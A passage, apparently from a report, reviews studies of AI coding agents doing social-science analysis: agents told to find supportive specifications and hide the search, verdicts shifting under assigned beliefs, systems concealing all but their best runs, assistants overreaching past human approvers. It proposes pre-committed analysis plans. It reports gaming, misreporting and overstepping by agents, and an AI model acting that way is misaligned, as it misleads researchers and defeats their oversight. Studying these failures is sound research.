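### Hints and instructions

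Research teams seldom assign an agent a political belief, but they often tell it what they hope to find. Bertran and colleagues tested how much such wording matters, using data on red cards in football, on how fast programmers work with AI tools, and on television news and political opinions. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate for each dataset and used five versions of the prompt. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as already convincing. The other two told the agent to search for the specification that most favoured the hypothesis, and the more forceful one also told it not to mention this in its report.

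Describing the hypothesis as convincing instead of doubtful had only a modest effect on how often agents declared it supported, while instructing them to search had a large effect. The rate of support differed between the sceptical prompt and the most forceful instruction by 34 percentage points in the television data and 66 in the programming data. An AI auditor that read the full transcripts rejected more than half of the sessions with search instructions and just over a fifth of the others, which narrowed the gap in support but did not close it.

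According to Miao and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) reports similar findings. Explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, as in p-hacking, while a standard or directional framing shifted the estimates only modestly.

In everyday use, a researcher can easily move from giving a hint to giving an instruction. Bertran and colleagues liken their mild framing to telling a coding assistant that a hypothesis is plausible, and their search instruction to asking it to find supporting evidence. A researcher who writes "we expect tutoring to help" has given the mild framing. One who sees a disappointing first result and writes "can you find out where it did help?" has come close to giving the search instruction, perhaps without noticing.

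In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested fourteen models on synthetic data about hospital mergers and prices, for which the right answer was known. They used both neutral prompts and prompts with cues about which outcome was wanted. The models that were most often right under neutral prompts were often the ones that the cues swayed most. Allen and Peterson suggest that the skill of seeing alternative analyses and reading context may also make a model responsive to what its user hopes for. An agent that knows only one way to analyse the data can't choose an analysis for its result or ask a human which one to use.

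### Estimates and verdicts

An instruction can change what an agent concludes while barely affecting its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did 20 runs with every prompt. In each run, the agent first wrote a research plan and was told not to analyse anything until the plan was finished. It then carried out the plan and gave a verdict on the hypothesis.

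With the default prompt, Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. When prompted instead to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis", it found support in 18 of 20. But the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent, a change within the margin of error. Codex's supportive verdicts rose from 3 to 5, and its estimates also hardly changed.

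The verdict could change because each run produced many estimates, covering six areas of social policy and more than one measure of immigration. The agent needed a rule to combine them into a single answer, such as declaring support only if at least four of the six areas showed a significant negative effect. Choosing this rule is an analysis choice like any other, and an agent that consults humans could already have seen all the estimates when it asks whether it is enough for most of them to have the expected sign.

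Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to runs whose plans left the rule out, but their counts only partly support this. An explicit rule appeared in 11 of 20 plans with the default prompt and 8 of 20 with the other prompt. With the other prompt, 18 runs found support, so at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule and at least 6 of the 8 with one must have done so. With the default prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. Either the agent wrote rules that were easier to satisfy, or it did not apply them. There is some evidence for both explanations. Demanding rules that counted significant results appeared in 6 plans with the default prompt but only 2 with the other, and the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2.

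Neither agent searched for a significant result when the prompt was neutral. In 35 of the 40 default runs, the agents reported a lack of support for the hypothesis. However, the prompt stated that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have made a null result more acceptable than it would be to a team hoping for a discovery.

### Different answers from the same survey

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that gave the agent an anti-immigration belief without asking for any particular result. They used the same international survey as Miao and colleagues and almost the same question, but got a different answer. The average estimates barely changed for either agent. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 of 20 for Codex, which is within sampling noise.

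Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. Alizadeh and colleagues made their agents write a plan before seeing any results and told them not to tune the results afterwards, whereas Miao and colleagues had theirs plan each new round after seeing the earlier results. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged all the models that an agent ran, which would hide any bias in picking one of them, while Miao and colleagues looked at the one specification the agent chose to report. Finally, Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, and Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, which is a smaller contrast.

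Neither experiment isolated the effect of the early plan, so we don't know whether it made the difference. This would be useful to know because a team can easily require a plan. The plans also did not strictly limit the analyses. Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many models as its plans implied, counting one planned model for each combination of policy outcome and immigration measure, although many of the extra models may have been robustness checks that the plans also mentioned.

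How strongly an agent holds a belief may also matter. The agents in Yang's experiment had no persona and no hint about the desired result, yet three of the four still shifted a great deal on a subject where they held firm views. Bertran and colleagues found that describing a hypothesis as plausible had little effect, but their topics were football referees, programming speed and television news. A model may have no strong opinion on these, and a sentence in a prompt may not give it one. A neutral prompt therefore keeps the team's hopes out of the instructions, but the agent may still bring expectations that nobody on the team knows about.

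### Which models the researchers tested

| Study | Models | What favoured one result | Effect on conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 Coder 480B | Wording of the prompt | Small for hints, large for instructions to search |
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 as a check | Assigned belief | Large for Sonnet 4.6, similar for GPT-5.4 |
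| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7; GPT-5.5 | Assigned belief, or instruction to select | None clear for the belief; large for the instruction with Opus 4.7, small with GPT-5.5 |
| Yang | Claude Opus 4.8; Gemini 3.5 Flash; GLM-5.2; GPT-5.6 Sol | The model's own prior belief | Large for three models, limited for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The oldest Claude models in the table date from autumn 2025, and the newest models from 2026. None of these four studies covers the flagship models that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since.

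The OpenAI models seem to become steadier down the table, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tasks and kinds of pressure also changed, so the table can't show whether the models improved. The Claude models show no such pattern. Opus 4.7 kept its estimates stable when it had an assigned belief but reversed its verdicts when instructed, and its successor, Opus 4.8, shifted strongly without any instruction.

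Agents under the same pressure can also respond by making different choices. Alizadeh and colleagues coded 193 modelling decisions and compared how Claude Code's and Codex's use of them changed when the agents were told to select supportive results. The changes in the two agents were uncorrelated (−0.06). For example, Claude Code used a common method that controls for stable differences between countries and for changes over time less often, while Codex used it more. A supervisor who has learned one agent's habits may therefore look for the wrong signs in another, and Alizadeh and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about AI bias from a single agent. A laboratory that switches models, or whose supplier updates one, would need to test again.

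### The missing experiment

None of the four experiments in the table measured whether an agent asks a human for a decision more often after an unfavourable result. Bertran and colleagues' agents worked without human oversight, and Alizadeh and colleagues' agents ran fully automatically. Yang lists testing only a single unguided session as a limitation, and notes that a knowledgeable user might challenge an agent's choices before it reaches a conclusion. Miao and colleagues suggest that future work study reporting by humans and AI together, because selective analysis could arise from their interaction.

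As a result, these studies provide no values for *s*<sub>fail</sub> and *s*<sub>sig</sub> (the probabilities of ending up with the alternative analysis after the default has failed or succeeded) when a human has to approve the switch. They also don't show which of the two would be larger. An agent that keeps working after an unwelcome result will come across more forks, and if its instructions tell it to ask about ambiguous choices, it will probably ask more often. But the agents in these experiments settled forks by themselves and wrote plausible reasons for what they did. Such an agent might seldom ask anything, and its bias would then show up in undisclosed choices that no human approved. An agent might also ask more after a welcome result, to get approval for keeping it.

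It is just as uncertain how seeing the results affects the way an agent words its questions. Miao and colleagues found that agents explained the same estimate differently depending on their assigned beliefs, but those explanations were working notes that nobody had to act on. An agent writing to an approver may be more careful to give both sides, or it may be more persuasive.

Yang's paired datasets would suit an experiment on escalation. Researchers could give the agent a human approver, keep the choice about follow-up variables, and count how often the agent asks about it when the baseline result fits its beliefs and when it conflicts with them. They could also compare how the agent words its questions and what it recommends. To measure the effect on false positives, they would need many datasets without a real effect, where the default analysis can succeed only by chance.

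## What a human approver can and cannot check

A human approval is evidence for an analysis choice only to the extent that the approver would have refused a worse one. In terms of probability, her approval multiplies the odds that an option is sound by

P(she approves a sound option) / P(she approves an unsound option).

Suppose an analysis option has an even chance of being sound. If the approver accepts 90 per cent of sound options and 30 per cent of unsound ones, her approval raises that chance to 75 per cent. If she still accepts 90 per cent of sound options but also accepts 80 per cent of unsound ones, her approval raises it only to 53 per cent.

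Readers of the tutoring paper will infer from the lead researcher's approval that the exclusion was reasonable and that nobody chose it for its p-value. Her approval is some evidence that the exclusion was reasonable, though both options were defensible and a competent approver might have accepted either. It gives no evidence about why the agent proposed the exclusion. The agent could have sent the same message whether or not it had seen the scores, and she would have given the same answer, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

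### Conditions for an independent check

An approver can check an agent's choice independently if she knows what the agent has tried, can't be swayed by the results without her readers knowing, can judge the question, and has nothing to gain from the answer. The lead researcher in the tutoring case met some of these conditions.

| Condition | The lead researcher |
|---|---|
| Knows which options the agent has tried | No. The agent didn't mention that it had run both comparisons |
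| Knows all the results, or is shielded from them | Only in part. She saw no p-values, but the agent wrote the question after seeing both |
| Has the expertise and the time | Probably. She knows the schools and had one question to answer |
| Does not gain from the favourable result | No. A significant effect would help her paper |

An approver usually cannot independently find out what the agent has tried. NDTV reported on a test in which two AI research systems ran an experiment several times and hid all but the best outcome. Shah, who spoke about the findings, warned that such misbehaviour is subtle and that a human author could easily miss it.

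It is hard for an agent to tell an approver what it has tried without also hinting at the results. If the agent had written that it had already run both comparisons and now recommended the exclusion, the researcher could have guessed which one had come out better. She can know about every attempt without learning the results only if the agent has not yet compared any scores. After the agent compares them, it can either withhold part of the history or let the results influence her.

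Hiding the p-values from a researcher doesn't remove her stake in the result. If she believes tutoring works, she will expect it to work best for pupils who attend, so she can predict which analysis option will probably favour her hypothesis.

### One analysis or several

The tutoring agent described one alternative and recommended it. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when they see only one of several reasonable analyses. The 48 participants knew some statistics but not enough to map out the alternative analyses themselves. Each participant considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question, experts had designed nine analyses, with estimates ranging from negative to positive.

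Participants first stated what they believed and how sure they were. For one question, they then saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or the lowest estimate. For the other, they saw either three analyses (the lowest, middle and highest) or all nine. They then stated their beliefs again. The researchers measured reliance as the fraction of the distance between the initial belief and the displayed result that a participant moved. A score of 0 means the participant ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it.

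Reliance on an extreme result was lower by 0.28 when participants saw several analyses. The table gives standardised effects, with uncertainty intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Several analyses instead of one | Nine instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on an extreme result | −0.63 (−0.99 to −0.24) | −0.20 (−0.74 to 0.34) |
| Distance of final belief from the middle estimate | −0.38 (−0.76 to 0.00) | −0.24 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
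| Width of the range they thought plausible | 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.39) | 0.03 (−0.40 to 0.44) |
| Time spent reviewing | 0.96 (0.68 to 1.25) | 0.18 (−0.42 to 0.74) |
| Mental load from the task's complexity | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 0.22 (−0.36 to 0.78) |
| Productive mental effort | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.50) | −0.14 (−0.75 to 0.43) |

Seeing several analyses took participants more than two minutes longer and made the task feel harder, but it moved their beliefs towards the middle of the range. It hardly widened the range of answers they thought plausible, so many may have changed their estimate without becoming much less certain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a sample of three may be a good compromise between understanding and effort. Their evidence is weak, because they had not preregistered the comparison of three with nine and every interval includes zero.

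The estimate for reliance also depends on a choice the researchers made after seeing the data. They disclose that they removed extreme values their preregistered plan would have kept. The result for distance from the middle estimate did not need that exclusion and is in the same direction.

Few participants thought of alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, six of the 48 named a specific control variable or statistical model, and ten said only that they would change the variables or the model in some way. An approver like these participants will mostly judge the option in front of her, and will not ask why the agent suggested an attendance cutoff of 85 per cent instead of 80, or why it brought up attendance and not missing test scores.

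A lead researcher would probably name more alternatives than these participants did, but many people who approve analyses are not statisticians. Wu (2026), writing about AI agents in clinical research, notes that not all clinician-researchers have the statistical expertise such analysis requires. Expertise is not a complete defence either. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, argues that AI can bias researchers without their noticing, and that warning people about a biased system does not help them avoid its effects.

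Showing several analyses with their estimates could also let an approver with a stake in the outcome pick the favourable result. In this experiment the display always included the estimates, and one participant responded to the variety by choosing the analysis that best matched her or his beliefs. A viewer that shows the options without the estimates, as *ForkSCOPE* does, would prevent this, but the experiment did not test whether people still rely less on one analysis when they can't see how much the estimates differ.

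### What people approve when an agent asks

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured beliefs, not approvals. The closest evidence on approvals comes from ordinary tasks outside research. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

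Yan compared three ways of giving permission. In the case-by-case design, participants approved or refused every action. In the automated design, a model let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. In the rule-based design, participants set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

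| Design | Participants | Overreach requests approved | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case by case | 34 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| Automated review | 44 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| Rules in advance | 35 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

After adjustment, the rule-based design blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% interval 8 to 32). It also blocked about 15 points less than automated review, though that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rule-based group late in recruitment, but the gap was similar in the original randomised sample.

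This is only weak evidence against deciding in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because a participant approved them. "Allow" and "never" rules blocked 31 of the 46 overreaching actions they covered (67 per cent), while participants refused only 66 of the 199 that came to them under "ask" rules (33 per cent). People who write "never" may be more cautious to begin with, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.

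An analysis plan can contain the same kind of empty rule. For example, "The agent will consult the lead researcher about exclusions" does not specify what will be excluded, and it allows the agent to consult her after it has seen the scores.

Participants also approved some requests that conflicted with their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, they had said what they wanted the assistant to do in a set of examples. In the rule-based group, participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach requests that matched an example to which they had answered "never". Participants in all three groups still reported a high sense of control.

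### How far the comparison with research goes

With both permission prompts and methodological questions, the agent decides what to propose, the person sees one proposal at a time, and the proposal usually looks helpful. Almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for one. An offer to remove pupils who rarely attended school from the analysis is helpful in much the same way.

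Two differences between the cases suggest that methodological questions are harder to screen than permission prompts. Yan's participants could tell that an action went too far by comparing it with the assigned task, but the tutoring researcher could not find the fault by studying the proposal, because the problem was when the agent made it. Yan's prompts also described each action without recommending it, whereas the tutoring agent argued for the exclusion.

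Other differences favour the researcher. She knows her field, has more than a few minutes to decide, and could damage her reputation with a bad decision, whereas Yan's participants risked nothing. Their approval rates therefore can't be used to estimate *a*, the probability that an approver chooses the alternative analysis. The experiment does show that requiring a person's approval can fail to prevent much of the unwanted behaviour, even while that person feels in control.

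### Too many questions

A team worried about hidden choices may tell its agent to ask about everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls the likely result approval fatigue, in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. The paper also describes anchoring bias, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An approver who is short of time is especially likely to read the recommendation first.

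The approver's workload can soon become unmanageable. If an agent runs 12 analyses a day with ten choices in each, and each choice needs five minutes of review, the approver needs ten hours a day. In the simulations in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), sending every decision to a reviewer was less safe than sending only some, but this result followed from an assumption that reviewers become less reliable as requests pile up.

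In Yan's experiment, the case-by-case group answered the most prompts, 18 each, and approved the smallest share of overreach, while the rule-based group answered about 11 and approved the largest share. This doesn't support the idea that more requests always mean more approvals. But the whole session took about 11 minutes on average, which is too short to show the fatigue of a working week.

People may also avoid deciding for reasons other than tiredness. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues offered people a menu of investments and found that those who had to consider their choice were more willing to let someone else choose. The effect appeared even among experienced decision-makers. A researcher who receives a long and balanced account of an attendance rule might likewise tell the agent to do whatever it thinks best.

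Asking an approver fewer questions creates a risk specific to data analysis. The natural way to save her time is to ask only about choices that affect the result, and the easiest way for an agent to find those choices is to run the alternatives. The agent has then seen the results before it writes any questions, which makes her sign-off outcome-dependent. To avoid this, the agent would have to select choices by something other than their effect on the result, such as the number of pupils that an exclusion would remove.

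### Separating the approver from those who benefit

Mitchell and colleagues observe that the user of an agent has to pursue a goal with it and oversee it at the same time. In research, the lead investigator who wants the finding often also signs off the analysis. A team could separate these roles by giving the sign-off to someone who did not propose the hypothesis, will not be an author and does not depend on the project's funding.

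Having an outsider approve the choices would remove the approver's own interest from the decision, but not the extra false positives that come from questions the agent asks after seeing the results. An outsider also knows less about the schools, so she depends more on the agent's account of them. If the agent writes that absentees "were hardly exposed to the programme", the lead researcher may remember that some of them were tutored at home, but the outsider has to take the agent's word for it.

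Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate their overseers to protect attention, but rotation does not remove the conflict of interest if every overseer is a co-author.

### Where the responsibility goes

A sign-off changes who has to answer for a choice, even if the approver has examined very little. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (*Hastings Center Report*) lists responsibility gaps among the risks of using agents in science. Two more detailed accounts describe how such gaps arise, one through concealment and the other through overload.

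Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe the concealment. By their definition, people launder their agency when all of the following are true:

- They are morally responsible for some matter.
- They ensure that another person, process or thing has a causal part in it.
- They present this other party as having some relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
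- In doing so, they hide how far they caused the outcome themselves.
- As a result, they fail to account properly for something they are responsible for.

Their example is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject without angering the colleagues who teach it. The chair appoints a committee whose members all want the subject gone, then tells the angry colleagues that the committee decided. They can't demand the chair's real reasons, because the chair appears only to have delegated the decision. In a second version, the chair also expects the committee to abolish the subject, but delegates because of a commitment to democratic decisions. This is not laundering, because the chair has no hidden reasons to explain.

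The tutoring agent resembles the dishonest chair in that it brings in a respected person, relies on her standing and leaves its own part in the outcome unclear. But an AI agent doesn't meet the definition, which applies only to someone who is morally responsible. Rubel and colleagues hold that resentment and admiration are not reasonable reactions to machines, and that a responsible party must be open to demands for justification.

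The lead researcher doesn't fit either, as long as she didn't know about the earlier comparisons. She took responsibility for the exclusion instead of passing it on. Rubel and colleagues also require a responsible person to have had access to the relevant facts, and the agent had withheld the most important one. Others could still fairly ask why she didn't find out what the agent had run.

The situation is different for a researcher who has noticed over several projects that the agent asks about exclusions only after a first comparison has failed, and that its suggestions usually rescue the finding. Suppose she keeps the arrangement and writes in each paper that the agent flagged a problem with the data and that she reviewed it. This case meets every part of the definition, with the agent in the role of the committee. She is responsible for the analysis, presents the agent's flag as neutral,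 and hides her reliance on a procedure whose outcome she could predict. If she had told the agent to ask about attendance in every trial before comparing scores, she would resemble the democratic chair, even if she always gave the same answer.

Overload can keep an approver from checking a decision even when nothing is concealed. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes companies where AI agents produce software faster than people can review it. It defines a responsibility vacuum as a decision for which nobody has both authority and capacity. Authority is the formal right to decide, and capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision and how it could fail.

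In Romanchuk and Bondar's model, agents generate decisions at a rate *G*, and a reviewer can properly verify them at a rate *H*. While *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can understand what she approves. Once *G* exceeds *H* by a large enough factor, she stops inspecting the work itself and relies on substitutes, such as a signal that the automated tests have passed. Adding more automated tests makes this worse, because it gives her more reassuring signals but no more time. The system records the same approval whether or not she understood the work. This is a structural argument, and Romanchuk and Bondar do not measure any real reviewers. They also limit it to decisions that are irreversible or harmful if wrong, so it applies more clearly to the analysis that a team publishes than to one it can still revise.

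The tutoring case fits the definition of a responsibility vacuum better than it fits the explanation, which is overload. The researcher had the authority to exclude the absentees but didn't know about the two p-values, while the agent knew about them but lacked that authority. The researcher wasn't overloaded, since she had only one question to answer and plenty of time. Lack of information can therefore create a vacuum without overload, and hiring more approvers would not fix it.

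A sign-off can also be badly biased without a vacuum. Suppose the agent shows both p-values to a researcher with an interest in the result, and she picks 0.03. She has the authority to decide and understands exactly what she is deciding, but her interest makes her choice unreliable.

Romanchuk and Bondar suggest that organisations could make someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions or for the system that produces them. This suits outcome-dependent sign-off well, because a person responsible for the agent's questioning procedure could compare the trials in which the agent asked about attendance with those in which it did not.

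### What approvers know that agents do not

Human approvers are still of some use. The participants in Yan's case-by-case group were laypeople making quick decisions with nothing at stake, yet they filtered out more than half of the overreaching actions. Only 40 per cent of those actions went ahead, compared with 94 per cent of the required ones. By the ratio at the start of this section, an approval multiplied the odds that an action belonged to the task by about 2.3. Required actions made up 61 per cent of those the assistant proposed and about 79 per cent of those that participants approved.

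Approvers may also grow more critical when they can compare several analyses. Two participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study themselves raised the possibility of p-hacking. Another said that seeing several analyses felt like more work than relying on a single answer from the AI, and several felt more in control.

The strongest argument for asking people is that they know things that are not in the data. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of a class trip to an aquarium. The agent finds the correct price for state residents, but some of the children live in other states. The agent could not have learned this from the aquarium's website, but the teacher could have corrected it at once if the agent had mentioned its assumption. In *Atlas* (2026), a study of how researchers make sense of long agent runs, one participant complained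 that agents make such choices silently even when they are a matter of taste, which the participant thought agents lack. Participants also delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. By asking questions selectively, an agent may therefore gain more trust than it deserves.

The lead researcher in the tutoring case might know that the sessions ran late and that some tired pupils missed school the next morning. Tutoring would then have affected attendance, so dropping the absentees would remove different kinds of pupils from the two groups. She would be right to refuse the exclusion, however sensible the agent's argument sounded. Or she might know that one school had recorded attendance wrongly for a month, and propose a correction that the agent had not considered. She would not need to see any test scores to do either, so the agent could have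 used all of this knowledge before it compared the groups.

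## Settling choices before any result exists

A team can avoid outcome-dependent sign-off at most forks by deciding them before the agent compares any outcomes. The procedure has six steps:

1. The agent lists the forks it can foresee, with the defensible options at each and its own default option.
2. The agent sorts the forks by how much they could move the conclusion.
3. The agent puts the important forks to the approver in one batch and keeps its default option at the others.
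4. The team records all the answers and defaults as commitments, which are dated, unalterable records of analysis choices whose results nobody knows yet.
5. The team writes if-then rules for problems that may turn up later.
6. The team gives the agent access to the outcomes.

The last step needs an access restriction as well as an instruction. If the tutoring agent already has the test scores in its working folder, it may open the file while checking for missing values, and the approver can't tell from its questions whether it did. The team can keep the scores in a separate file that the agent can't open until the commitments exist.

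An agent that asks the approver one question at a time can stop asking once it sees a favourable result. If it sends all its questions before running the first comparison, the results can't affect which questions the approver receives.

### The attendance question on day one

On day one, the tutoring agent has the plan, the list of pupils and their attendance records, but no scores. It could tell the lead researcher that the plan has no attendance rule and that it will keep all 400 pupils unless she decides otherwise. It would explain what each option measures, list cutoffs of 80, 85 and 90 per cent with the number of pupils each would remove, and ask her to choose the main analysis and any secondary one.

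The agent should count the absentees across both groups together. If it reported that the tutored group happened to have better attendance, the person approving the analysis could guess that keeping everyone in the analysis would favour tutoring, because pupils who attend more tend to score higher.

Suppose she replies that the late sessions may have kept some pupils at home the next morning, so the main analysis should include everyone. She also asks for a secondary analysis of pupils with at least 80 per cent attendance. When the scores arrive, the team reports p = 0.21 as its main result and p = 0.03 as a secondary one. If she had chosen on day one to exclude pupils with attendance below 80 per cent, the team could have reported 0.03 as an ordinary test, even if she had expected the exclusion to help her hypothesis.

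### Finding forks with shuffled data

An agent that only thinks about the analysis will miss forks. Balaji and colleagues mapped 223 finished analyses, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams, of whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. They found 317 forks. Of the forks that analysts reached most often, 60 per cent had no counterpart in an expert list for the same data.

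A team can look for forks in advance by having several agents analyse a copy of the data in which any effect is due to chance. In the tutoring trial, the team would shuffle the labels "tutored" and "not tutored" among the pupils, have 20 agents each write a complete analysis, and chart where their scripts diverge. Balaji and colleagues used their tool to chart analyses of real data and did not test it in this way. The agents that analyse the shuffled copy should not work on the real analysis, because shuffling the labels hides the effect of tutoring but still lets the agents see how the absentees scored.

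The chart should come from the agents' code because the written reports alone revealed only about 64 per cent of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53 per cent of those in the human ones. ForkSCOPE assigns two choices to different forks if one competent analyst could do both in one script. For example, an attendance cutoff and a rule for missing scores belong to different forks, while attendance cutoffs of 80 and 90 per cent share a fork because they are alternatives for the main analysis.

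Balaji and colleagues call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and its effective number of options exceeds 1.5. The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the options' squared shares, counting "never reached this fork" as an option. An even split between two options gives 2, while a 90 to 10 split gives about 1.2. Only 17 of the 317 forks were pivotal.

However, how much analysts disagree about a choice is an imperfect guide to how much it affects the result. The 17 pivotal forks predicted about a quarter of the variation in whether an analysis supported the hypothesis, but only 3 per cent of the variation in the estimated effect. Some rare choices also mattered, such as dropping a sensitive control variable, which only 22 of the 223 analyses did.

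For a more direct measure, the team can run both options on 1,000 shuffled copies of the data and count how often only one gives a significant result. For an exclusion that drops a fifth of the sample, the correlation of 0.89 calculated earlier implies that the options disagree in about 4.2 per cent of copies, compared with 9.5 per cent for two independent analyses. The team can also add an artificial effect to the shuffled scores. If that effect would be significant in the full sample half the time, and is equally large among the absentees, the options disagree in about 16 per cent of copies.

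The agent can use this ranking to see how much each choice could change the conclusion, without learning which option would give a more favourable result on the real data. It can therefore save the approver's time by asking only about influential choices, without first running the alternatives on the real scores.

Charting the 223 analyses cost $804 in model calls, or about $3.60 each, on top of the cost of producing them. The chart also varies somewhat between runs. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the step that groups options into forks on identical input, the number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317. The variation was mostly in forks that few analyses reached. In one complete build, more than ten analyses reached each of 40 forks, and all 40 appeared identically in a second build.

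### Preregistration and Registered Reports

Preregistration is the established way to commit to an analysis in advance. Researchers deposit their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan in a public registry before they collect data. In a Registered Report, a journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to accept the study before the results exist, so a significant result no longer improves the chance of publication.

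*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reviews early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is consistent with preregistration limiting p-hacking, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

Vaccaro's own template is for experiments in which AI agents are the participants. One such experiment tests whether a number that a model has just read biases its estimates. Vaccaro ran this test with 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. The bias was stronger than is typical in humans for some combinations, and absent or reversed for others.

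Three parts of the template would also suit studies in which an agent does the analysis:

- **Pilot history:** researchers state how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. For a research agent, the equivalent is a list of everything it has already computed.
- **Attestation:** researchers confirm that data collection has not begun. Research agents often work on existing data, so the team would instead confirm that the agent has not read the outcomes, and could check this against the run log.
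- **Staged rules:** researchers may change the design after a pilot if they wrote down beforehand what would trigger each change. In Vaccaro's example, they give the model more context if its accuracy is below 20 per cent and harder items if it is above 90.

Some researchers have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, but Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes an undisclosed search easy. A more serious problem is that a team can explore first and then register the analysis that gave the best result. The pilot history makes this riskier for the team, but Vaccaro concedes that researchers can still lie.

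### Sealing the plan

A cryptographic hash can show that nobody has edited a plan. It is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even a comma in the file produces a different string. A team can publish the hash at the start, keep the plan private, and release the plan with the results. Readers can then recalculate the hash and check that it matches the published one.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, did this in a study of why a small AI model plays a video game worse in real time. Their equivalent of the sealed test scores was the random seeds, the numbers that determine how each simulated game unfolds. Before opening the seeds for an experiment, they froze and hashed its plan. They also tested every analysis script on cases with known answers before using it on any results.

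The plans set numerical thresholds for verdicts. A retrained model would count as a strong success only if, among other conditions, its remaining shortfall in decision quality was at most 2 percentage points. The retrained model improved, but its shortfall stayed above 2 points, so Shin and colleagues reported a partial success. Without that rule, they could have decided how much improvement was enough after seeing the result.

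A hash doesn't record when the plan was written, so the team needs an outside party, such as a public registry, to date it. It also doesn't show that the plan was the only one. A team could hash ten plans with different attendance rules and reveal only the one that worked, unless the registry lists every plan the team has deposited.

### If-then rules

Some problems are foreseeable even though nobody knows whether they will occur. Ashton proposes an "analysis contract" that classifies each requirement of a statistical method by what the analyst must do if the data fail it. A stop means that the analysis can't proceed as planned, a flag requires a documented sensitivity analysis, and a branch leads to further requirements. The tutoring team could write one rule of each kind:

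- **Stop:** if more than a third of the scores are missing, the agent makes no comparison and consults the lead researcher.
- **Flag:** if a school has recorded attendance wrongly, the agent reports the attendance analysis with and without that school.
- **Branch:** if pupils have changed schools, the agent counts them at their original school and checks that their scores come from the same test.

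A rule is specific enough if two programmers would write equivalent code from it. "The agent will handle outliers appropriately" fails this test. A rule that only tells the agent to ask later also fails, and this kind of rule protected participants least in Yan's experiment.

A rule written in advance can still raise the false-positive rate if its trigger depends on the difference between the groups. Suppose the team commits to dropping the absentees if the full comparison is not significant. If the exclusion removes a fifth of the sample, the false-positive rate is about 7.1 per cent, because the team has two chances to find a significant result. Because the rule is written down, the team can calculate this rate and set a stricter cutoff to bring it back to 5 per cent. It is simpler to use triggers that don't involve the difference between the groups.

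Ashton's contract has a weakness of this kind. The analyst completes three conditions in order: a list of what the method requires, an audit of the data, and a statement that fixes the main analysis and says what would make the result untrustworthy. For studies that compare groups over time, the audit includes a plot of the outcome in each group. The plot can reveal that the groups were already diverging before the programme began, but if it includes later periods, it also shows the analyst the apparent effect before the main analysis is fixed. A team can avoid this by plotting only the periods before the programme. Ashton notes that the contract has not been systematically tested in the field, and expects organisations that reward favourable findings to treat such commitments as revisable.

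### Making the agent follow the plan

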